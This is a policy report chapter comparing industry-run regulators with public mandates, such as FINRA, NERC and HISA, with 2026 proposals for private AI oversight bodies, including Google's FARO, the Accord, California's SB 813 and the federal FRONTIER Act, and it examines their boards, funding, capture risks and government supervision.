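# Governing industry-run bodies that are given public duties in AI oversight

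## What an industry-run body with a public mandate is

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company, both oversee firms that trade stocks and bonds for customers. Brokerage firms pay for most of FINRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a registered broker may not trade securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, trades only on an exchange where it is a member, or has an exemption from the SEC. FINRA is the only such association for firms that deal with the public. According to its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), more than 3,250 firms and 625,000 individual brokers work under its rules. FINRA writes those rules, examines the firms, orders them to repay customers they have harmed, and can expel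 them, which usually ends their business.

Governments have made similar arrangements for the power grid, music royalties, horse racing and hospital inspection. The idea reached artificial intelligence in 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in July (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*) and California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to designate private organizations that verify AI systems. These plans rest on the assumption that a body run or paid for by an industry will decide against that industry when its duties require it. Brokers, power companies and music publishers have tested that assumption for years, in some cases decades.

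### The terms

A *public mandate* is a duty or power that a private body receives by statute, official designation or government recognition. Private bodies with a public mandate differ mainly in whether they write rules, enforce them, or check whether others have followed them.

A *self-regulatory organization* (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms in an industry. In *supervised self-regulation*, a government agency, the *supervisor*, must approve the SRO's rules and can overrule its decisions. The SEC is FINRA's supervisor. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC approves or rejects most new rules and can add to or delete from existing ones on its own initiative. It can also cancel or reduce a penalty an SRO imposes, suspend or revoke the SRO's registration, and remove a director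 who wilfully breaks the rules or fails without excuse to enforce them.

An SRO can also exist without a supervisor. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own body to raise standards at each other's plants. No agency has to approve what that body asks of its members, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the plants directly.

Some people who know FINRA well deny that it is an SRO. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2017) that it is not the self-regulatory body some imagine. Representative Lisa McClain made a related complaint at a House hearing in March 2026, that FINRA's staff write the binding rules rather than the industry's own people (Britton 2026, *House Subcommittee Considers Bill to Fold FINRA into SEC*). The objection has some merit, since most of FINRA's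 board are public governors (the general term is *independent members*), who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. But the label fits well enough, because firms must belong to FINRA and pay it, and they elect some of the governors and advise on draft rules through 13 standing committees.

A *designated evaluator* is a private organization that government has approved to test or certify companies or their products. California's SB 813 calls its version an *independent verification organization* (IVO). In the simplest version, an evaluator checks firms against requirements that somebody else wrote, as an accreditor does when it inspects a hospital. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a more ambitious design, in which government would set the outcomes, such as a tolerable accident rate, and license private regulators to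 work out how to reach them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation, in which the regulated industry sets the goals.

A *standards body* writes technical specifications and leaves enforcement to others. For example, the Society of Automotive Engineers publishes J1771, a private standard for equipment that identifies the refrigerant in a car's air conditioning. The standard has no legal force of its own, but California wrote it into a regulation, as Clark and Hadfield note. Since then, every repair shop in the state that services car air conditioning has needed equipment that meets the standard. The state inspects the shops and issues any fines.

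A *trade association* may have the same member firms as an SRO and publish a code of conduct, but it has no public mandate, and a firm that dislikes the code can leave. American securities dealers formed a voluntary national organization in 1936, but only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers ever joined, according to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). Dealers and the SEC both concluded that the organization needed legal status, which the Maloney Act of 1938 provided. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most of the leading AI developers belong, is in roughly the same position as the dealers' organization in 1936. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

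A *voluntary pledge* is weaker still, because it need not involve any separate organization. The company that makes the promise also interprets it and can withdraw it. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee on new model releases, saying that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Accord, the set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is also a voluntary pledge.

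### Six bodies

The six bodies below appear again in the chapters on boards, votes, conflicts, payment and audits. Several are funded by a *levy*, a compulsory charge on an industry to pay for its oversight, though the firms being overseen are not always the ones charged.

| Body | Source of power | What it may do | Who pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (stockbrokers) | Maloney Act of 1938; registration with the SEC | Write and enforce conduct rules, examine firms, fine and expel them, run arbitration | Mostly member firms | SEC |
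| North American Electric Reliability Corporation, NERC (power grid) | Energy Policy Act of 2005; certification by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Write reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and penalize violations | Electricity users, through charges on utilities | FERC, and Canadian authorities for Canada |
| Mechanical Licensing Collective, MLC (songwriting royalties) | Music Modernization Act of 2018; designation by the US Copyright Office | Run a single licence that covers songs on streaming services; collect and pay out the royalties | Streaming services, through a levy that federal copyright judges set or approve | Copyright Office |
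| SoundExchange (recording royalties) | Copyright Act; designation by the Copyright Royalty Judges | Collect and pay out royalties for recordings on internet and satellite radio | Record labels and performers, by deduction from their royalties | Copyright Royalty Judges |
| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, HISA | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 | Write and enforce racetrack-safety and anti-doping rules | The racing industry, directly or through state racing commissions | Federal Trade Commission |
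| Joint Commission (hospitals) | Social Security Act; approval by the federal Medicare agency | Accredit hospitals, which can then bill Medicare without a routine state inspection | The hospitals it accredits | Medicare agency |

Only FINRA fits the textbook definition of an SRO. NERC and HISA write and enforce rules similarly, but NERC's standards bind grid companies whether or not they join, and trainers and jockeys register with HISA without becoming members. The Joint Commission is a designated evaluator, and a hospital that dislikes it can use a rival accreditor or state inspectors instead. The two music bodies mostly collect and distribute royalties, but they belong in the comparison because government gave each a job that no competitor may do, and because the people who control such a body and the people who pay for it can be on opposite sides of the market. At the MLC, streaming services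 pay for the administration while music publishers hold most of the board votes.

### Why governments delegate

Congress had practical reasons for relying on self-regulation in the 1930s, which the SEC's 2004 release lists, and the case for it has changed little since. Securities trading was complicated, so the people writing and enforcing the rules ought to know it from the inside. Policing it from Washington would have been expensive, and Congress in 1938 expected that direct regulation by the SEC would bring branch offices, bureaucracy and "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation". An SRO could also hold members to ethical standards above the legal minimum. Dealers also preferred regulation by their peers, which made the law easier to pass.

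AI proposals rely most on the advantage of speed, which in the securities case comes from deadlines set by statute. The SEC has 45 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to approve it, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend that by another 45. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with the one extension the statute allows. If the SEC misses the deadlines, the rule counts as approved. FINRA's interpretations of existing rules and changes to its fees take effect the day it files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Federal agencies rarely make their own rules that quickly.

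The other advantages are higher pay and a budget that does not depend on Congress. Thomas argues that an AI body with industry funding could pay market wages, which government agencies cannot do because of salary limits. FINRA, a private regulator, already pays far above the federal scale. McClain, who was criticizing it, put its chief executive's pay for 2025 at $3.6 million. Longo (2026), in *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*, put FINRA's budget at roughly $1.5 billion, most of it from the firms it regulates. Thomas gives $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC spends.

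None of these advantages strictly requires a private body. Congress could let an agency charge the industry, keep the money, pay competitive salaries and issue rules under short deadlines. McClain's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Bill 2689* (2025), would move all of FINRA's powers to the SEC two years after enactment, but it has no provision on fees, staff or salaries. Representative Brad Sherman, who calls himself agnostic on the merger, told the March hearing that if the SEC takes over the work, it should also take over the revenue. When he asked whether anyone in the room thought fewer people could do FINRA's job, nobody raised a hand.

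Industry can fund an oversight body without controlling it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress took the oversight of company auditors away from a system built by the accountants' professional institute. The replacement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Listed companies fund it, and in 2004 they paid $101 million. A bill now in Congress would go further by making the board an office of the SEC while keeping the fees that fund it, according to Rep. Wagner's office's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act Section by Section*. A House committee approved the package on 30 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Kim’s REG Act advanced by committee* (2026). Britain did something similar for finance as a whole in 1997, when it merged nine regulators into one authority with statutory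 powers and gave up its equivalent of SROs.

However, the SEC made one real attempt at direct regulation. For some years, under a programme called SECO, it regulated dealers who had stayed out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. It eventually asked Congress to end the programme because it could not carry out the detailed work. This gives some support to delegation, but the SEC depended on annual appropriations and could not simply keep what the industry paid, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an agency with FINRA's budget and pay scale would perform.

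Speed is harder for a government agency to copy. Federal agencies move slowly partly because the law requires them to hear and answer objections, and an agency without those duties would be faster but less accountable. The SEC also warned in 2004 that it would be making any direct rules in a political environment. The argument for delegation is therefore mostly that legislatures will not give agencies the money and freedom they would need. That is often true, and it supports industry funding and advice. It gives much less support to industry control of the board or the votes, which needs a separate justification.

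### Capture, neutrality and honest expertise

*Neutrality* means deciding by the mandate, without favouring the industry, particular members or the government of the day. *Capture* means steering a regulator away from its mandate and toward the interests of those it regulates. A decision that pleases the industry is not evidence of capture if the mandate called for it. A bad decision is not evidence of capture either if nobody steered it, since regulators also make ordinary mistakes.

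Industry knowledge makes this difficult to apply. Thomas suggests that AI companies lend their research and safety staff to the technical committees that would write an SRO's audit rules. Suppose a committee drafts a rule that every powerful model must pass a certain test for dangerous biological knowledge before release. An engineer on loan from one of the companies objects that the test fails a third of harmless models. The engineer is right, but their employer also plans to release a model next month, and the test would delay it.

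If the committee ignores the objection because of where it came from, it will enforce a bad test, which does not serve the mandate. If it drops the test on the engineer's word and puts nothing in its place, the company gets what it wanted and the public loses a safeguard. A committee that relied honestly on the expertise would ask for the data, have someone with no stake in the release repeat the measurement, and fix or replace the test. The engineer's objection is the same in all three cases, so whether capture happens depends on how the committee responds.

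Nobody has to be corrupt for this to happen. The SEC conceded in 2004 that independent directors would rely on industry directors for expertise, and that this could weaken the protection their independence was meant to give. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further in the NASD era, arguing that expertise is wasted on a regulator with no incentive to make rules that benefit investors. The engineer's case is worst when no outsider has the access or skill to repeat the measurement. Outsiders then can't tell honest reliance from capture, and the committee may not be able to either. This is a real concern for AI because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

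### Four ways neutrality fails

Most people use "capture" to mean that a body favours the industry over the public. A large SEC inquiry of 1961–63 concluded that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) have a natural tendency to protect their members, and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant SEC oversight. An SRO can favour its members in the rules it writes or in how it enforces them. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply.

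*Favouring some members over others* can happen even while the public is well protected. A strict safety rule that the biggest firms already meet, but that is very expensive for their smaller rivals, may be good for customers and still break neutrality. Congress addressed this risk in securities through the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, which requires an association's rules to assure members fair representation in choosing directors and to spread dues equitably. Favouritism can also mean leniency. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. The SEC's release identified one possible cause, a regulator's dependence on a few large members for a disproportionate share of its fees. Thomas guesses that an AI body might have a dozen members, so each would matter far more to its budget than almost any broker does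 to FINRA's.

*Doing nothing* is easy to miss because the body still has rules and an office. In the report of that same inquiry, the SEC (1963) recalled an early fear that self-regulators might treat the system as "a device to avoid regulation altogether", and judged that the fear had some basis. More recently, FINRA gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by marking them as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA had applied the label to no firms in its first year, and counted at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigators, who have an interest in FINRA looking lax, and its list of 13 rests on its own reading of public records. The finding that FINRA restricted no firms is harder to dispute. Inaction can come from capture, but a body may also lack money or staff, or its members may be unable to agree on a rule. Whatever the cause,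 the public is unprotected, and often worse off than with no body at all, because legislators believe that somebody is handling the problem.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can fail to be neutral by *obeying the government of the day*, a failure that the word "capture" leaves out. Obedience is not wrong in itself, because a supervisor has to be able to overrule an SRO. Whether it is wrong depends on how the instruction arrives and what it asks for. When the SEC amends an SRO's rule under its statutory power, it must publish the text and its reasons and let interested people argue against it. To remove a director, it must give notice, offer a hearing and make findings on the record. An official who phones the chief executive to suggest closer or lighter scrutiny of a certain company follows none of these procedures.

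Informal pressure of that kind has a long history in securities regulation. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the agency to keep its powers like a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", in the hope of never using them. A Cato Institute commentary on AI regulation describes how the agency instead became more directly involved, with Congress widening its powers in 1975 and the agency also shaping SROs' conduct informally. Some of this pressure did good. The 1963 report credits what it calls official prodding for the NASD's handling of two abuses and for the New York Stock Exchange's floor-trading rules of 1945. Prodding can therefore correct inaction, but an administration could also use it to turn a private regulator against its opponents. To distinguish these uses, an outsider would need to know whether the agency was asking for something the mandate already required, which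 is hard to find out when the request was never written down.

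## The bodies proposed or being set up to oversee AI

Several plans for a private body to oversee frontier AI appeared in 2026. Google published one in June, and the head of its AI laboratory published another in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body of their own. Six companies also signed the Accord, California enacted SB 813, and members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators.

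These arrangements vary in what the private body may do, where its power comes from, who sits on its board, who pays for it and who supervises it. The plans from companies are fairly specific about testing and auditing but vague about board seats, votes and penalties, which matter most when a body has to act against its own members.

### Two plans based on FINRA

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the more detailed of the two, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, presented the idea on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* as a middle way between too much regulation and none.

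The FARO would keep standards for building, testing and releasing frontier models, and it would check companies' safety and security practices before they launch such a model in the United States. Any company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. Google thinks that training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, is a poor measure of danger. It would accept a threshold of 10^26 operations until there is a definition based on what a model can do, such as giving real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or the FARO itself could write that definition, and whichever does would decide which companies the FARO regulates.

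At first the oversight would be mostly procedural. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out which risks it looks for and what it will do when it finds them. An outside auditor could check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily. Google expects auditors to test compliance with common standards later, once the FARO has adopted some, but gives no date.

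Google would also limit what auditors see and who reads their reports. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards (companies' published summaries of a model's abilities and test results). The company could respond to the findings and propose fixes before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Google wants to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse of the security findings. The second concern is serious, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker. But the public would have to rely on the FARO's account of what the audits found.

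Google proposes a board with "a combination of independent directors and industry representatives" but does not say how many of each, so either group could hold a majority. It also does not explain how the board would vote on a standard, what the penalty for breaking one would be, or whether the FARO could stop a launch. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise the FARO. Google addresses the proposal to federal policymakers but does not say whether Congress would have to pass a law.

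The precedents that Google lists do not settle these points, because the bodies work very differently. Google describes them as private, industry-funded bodies that write and enforce binding rules on their members, subject to an agency's final veto. That description fits FINRA, but the list also includes the American Medical Association, a voluntary society, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints. State boards license doctors whether or not they join the association. A FARO modeled on the accounting board would have no industry seats, while one modeled on the medical association would have no power over a company that left.

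Three weeks later, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body, which would be either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or an SRO like FINRA. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger grew serious enough. Axios led with that feature in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), published on 14 July, the same day as the essay.

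The Standards Body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks and update the set regularly. This avoids one weakness of a compute threshold, which could miss a dangerous model if training became more efficient. The rules could cover companies from any country and both open and closed models. Start-ups and universities whose models score below the cutoff would be exempt.

Testing would be voluntary at first, with companies sharing their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", they could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Companies would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them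 secret from the companies, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

This plan is more ambitious than the FARO, which would rely on outside auditors and, in the early years, on each company's own framework. But "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum, so a company could comply by handing over its model the day before launch. Hassabis also does not specify who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the board decides, its industry members could delay the change for years by asking for better tests, possibly with good reason. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but again the essay does not say how many. Most of the money would come from industry, and the essay does not name a federal overseer.

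### The SEC plan and the Standards Authority

The plan that Bessent helped develop names the SEC as the new body's supervisor. The SEC has long experience of supervising private regulators but no special knowledge of AI, so it would depend on the new body to explain the rules under review. Google did not include the SEC among the possible supervisors it named in June.

The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight of an industry body, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and no such oversight was in place by late September. This is according to reporting by the technology publication The Information, summarized on 28 September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). An executive order would have been a weaker foundation than FINRA's, which is an act of Congress.

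According to the same reporting, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a body without government oversight, again modeled on FINRA. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies' working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Stan could not confirm it independently.

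FINRA is an odd model for the Authority, which would have no supervisor or compulsory membership, and whose founders have not said how it would enforce anything. Without enforcement, it would be a standards body as defined earlier, even if its structure resembled FINRA's. Meta and SpaceX signed the Accord but are not among the three companies planning the Authority, and nothing would require them to join, just as nothing required securities dealers to join their organization in 1936.

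The power to certify auditors could still matter. If the government, insurers or large customers came to expect a certified audit, the Authority would gain a public mandate through their recognition, even though no legislature had voted on who sits on its board. The audited companies would then run the body that certifies their auditors.

The Information's story came out in the same week that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Bill Gates also said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

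### The Accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both have a large stake in AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, welcomed the Accord as a voluntary step toward self-regulation that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The Accord is a set of promises, so it has no board or budget to examine.

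In September the companies made four commitments but gave no dates for them. The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The White House published the dates that evening in a post on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

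By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It is also to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

The committee is part of the company's own board, so its members are at most independent of management. As directors of an AI company, they have a tie to a regulated firm, so they are not independent in the sense that FINRA's public governors are. The auditor is the only outsider, and each company hires its own, which has drawn criticism. Stan points out that the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive the first report in 2028 without missing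 a deadline.

The task force also lacks a supervisor's powers. It agreed on the dates with the companies, but it cannot approve their internal standards or overrule an auditor, and the pledges remain voluntary. They settled the dates in a meeting rather than a rulemaking, so outsiders had no draft to object to. However, the White House published the result, and anyone can check in January which companies have named an auditor. The public usually learns less than this about informal pressure on a regulated industry.

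### California's SB 813

California passed a law under which a state agency will designate private evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law is much weaker than the bill McNerney introduced in February 2025.

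In that early version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. These organizations would have developed safety standards and certified AI models and applications against them. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, a legal presumption could have protected the developer from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A plaintiff can usually try to rebut a presumption, so this was somewhat less than full immunity, but it gave developers a strong reason to seek certification.

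By January 2026 the bill no longer relied on the Attorney General. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the analysis for that month's Senate vote, describes a new state commission on AI standards and safety within the Government Operations Agency. It lists a group named Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the outside organization that proposed it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the commission would have written two standards for auditors to apply, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety.

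The Legislature then removed the commission, the two standards and the presumption. The Senate accepted the Assembly's final changes by 37 votes to none on 30 August. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency itself.

By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the application requirements, the criteria for becoming an IVO, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. The grounds the agency must weigh for suspension include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in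 cybersecurity.

The industry's formal role is advisory. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The law sets no rules on who may sit on an IVO's board beyond the general independence criteria, and it imposes no levy to fund the scheme.

Each IVO must also report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its standards and methods, and on any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it left out. These reports cover the IVO itself, and the law does not require it to publish its assessment results or send them to the state. An IVO could therefore find a serious problem in a model, tell only the client, and still comply with the law.

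Developers have little reason to use the scheme. No company needs to hire an IVO to build or sell an AI system in California, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under such a standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A developer might want an audit for its effect on customers or a jury. That is a much smaller reward than the 2025 presumption, though it also does the public less harm if the evaluator is lax.

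A companion law, AB 1405, adds a registry of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may carry out a covered AI audit in the state without registering. A covered audit is an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

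The companies that signed the Accord are supposed to have hired their auditors a year before California must publish its criteria for designating auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), goes further than the other arrangements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

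The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A *very large* frontier developer has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, and two of the duties involve private evaluators.

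Every large developer would have to commission an independent audit once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own published safety framework, much as in the first stage of Google's plan, but the terms are considerably stricter. The auditor gets timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, whereas Google would supply predefined sets of documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise but does not need a licence.

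Very large developers would need a second evaluator, which the bill also calls an IVO. This one must hold a federal licence and would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

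The bill lets the IVO propose, in its licence application, the benchmarks and procedures it will use for measurement, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find adequate. This is close to Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, and it leaves a lot to judgment. Two competent evaluators could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a catastrophe, so whether a model passed would depend on which of them assessed it.

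At least every six months, the IVO would send an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary along with its own account. If the IVO later learned something that undermined an earlier report, it would have to file a supplement within seven days. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see everything on request.

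An IVO could not stop a release itself. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This would keep the most drastic decision with a public official, but a government unwilling to act could ignore the IVO's warning.

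The bill would protect evaluators almost completely from lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to foresee. A victim could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that kept to its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. But because victims could rarely win in court, an IVO's main incentive to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

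The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revoking an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a self-interested reason to report problems. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the officer who grants and revokes licences, so IVOs also have a reason to stay on good terms with the government of the day. Expert panels would advise on licences but not decide them.

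The developer chooses its own IVO, as under the Accord and in California. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest and funding rules for the licensed evaluators to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days, and it bans payment by result only in the part on annual audits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. Once the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with room for clients, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO. Even if Congress passed the bill at once, compulsory assessments would probably not begin before 2028.

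The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, as a target. SB 813 might survive because it places no duty on developers. An evaluator could then hold a Californian designation and a federal licence under different criteria, and both governments would call it an independent verification organization.

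### Where the Frontier Model Forum fits

The Frontier Model Forum is older than all of these plans. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit in 2023, after signing voluntary commitments at the White House. It aims to encourage discussion and joint work on AI safety.

The Forum does not license or certify anyone, and none of the plans would give it a public mandate. Google's white paper mentions it once, as an industry body whose guidelines the FARO could draw on, alongside the American National Standards Institute and the international standards organization, ISO. So the Forum could supply drafts to a regulator. Unlike the Forum, the Accord has no organization behind it, but it does contain dated promises that outsiders can check.

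The Standards Authority is the body most like the Forum, because companies would create both and no agency would supervise either. The Authority's founders intend it to set testing standards and certify auditors. If the founders never agree on how to enforce those standards, the two organizations would be nearly the same.

The table compares the candidates as they stood in early December 2026. "Open" marks a point that the published texts and press accounts do not settle.

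| Arrangement | What it may do | Source of power | Board | Who pays | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO (Google's proposal, June 2026) | Set standards and check practices before launch; penalties and power to block a launch: open | Federal action; whether by statute: open | Independent and industry members; shares: open | Industry | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency: open |
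| Frontier AI Standards Body (Hassabis's proposal, July 2026) | Test models, first voluntarily; later a model must pass before US deployment; who decides when: open | Federal action; whether by statute: open | Includes technical experts and open-source representatives; shares: open | Mostly industry | Federal; agency: open |
| Body in the plan Bessent helped develop | Open | Open | Open | Open | SEC |
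| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported plan, September 2026) | Set standards for testing and incident reports, certify auditors; enforcement: open | The companies' own agreement | Open | Open | None |
| The Accord (signed September 2026, dates added in December) | No separate body; each company hires an auditor; date for finishing the audit: open | Voluntary promise | None; a committee of each company's own board reviews compliance | Each company, for its own auditor | None; a White House task force agreed on the dates |
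| California IVOs (SB 813, signed September 2026) | Assess AI systems for companies that choose to hire them | State designation; criteria due by January 2028 | No rule on seats | The assessed company may pay, but not by result | Government Operations Agency |
| Annual auditors (FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026) | Check that a large developer follows its own framework | Duty on the developer to hire one; no licence | No rule on seats | The developer may pay, but not by result | None; Commerce receives the redacted report |
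| Federal IVOs (FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026) | Judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate; refer imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce | Federal licence | Open; left to regulations | The developer hires the IVO; payment terms: open | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

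## Government supervision and the legal limits of delegation

People planning private bodies to oversee AI have named several possible supervisors but have said little about what a supervisor could do. American courts look closely at a supervisor's powers. A firm can challenge a private regulator by arguing that Congress gave the regulator too much power and the supervising agency too little. Groups of racehorse owners and trainers won part of such a case in June 2026, and an AI company that lost a dispute with an industry-run regulator would have good reason to bring a similar one.

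### The supervisor's powers

The table shows which of seven common powers three federal agencies hold over the private bodies they supervise.

| Power | SEC, over FINRA | FERC, over NERC | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve new rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amend rules | Yes | No | Yes, since an amendment of 2022 |
| Order a rule by a deadline | Yes, and can write the rule itself | Yes, but NERC writes it | Can write the rule itself |
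| Hear appeals against penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve the budget | No, though it reviews fees | Yes | Yes |
| Remove directors | Yes, for cause | No express power | No |
| Withdraw the mandate | Yes | Yes | No |

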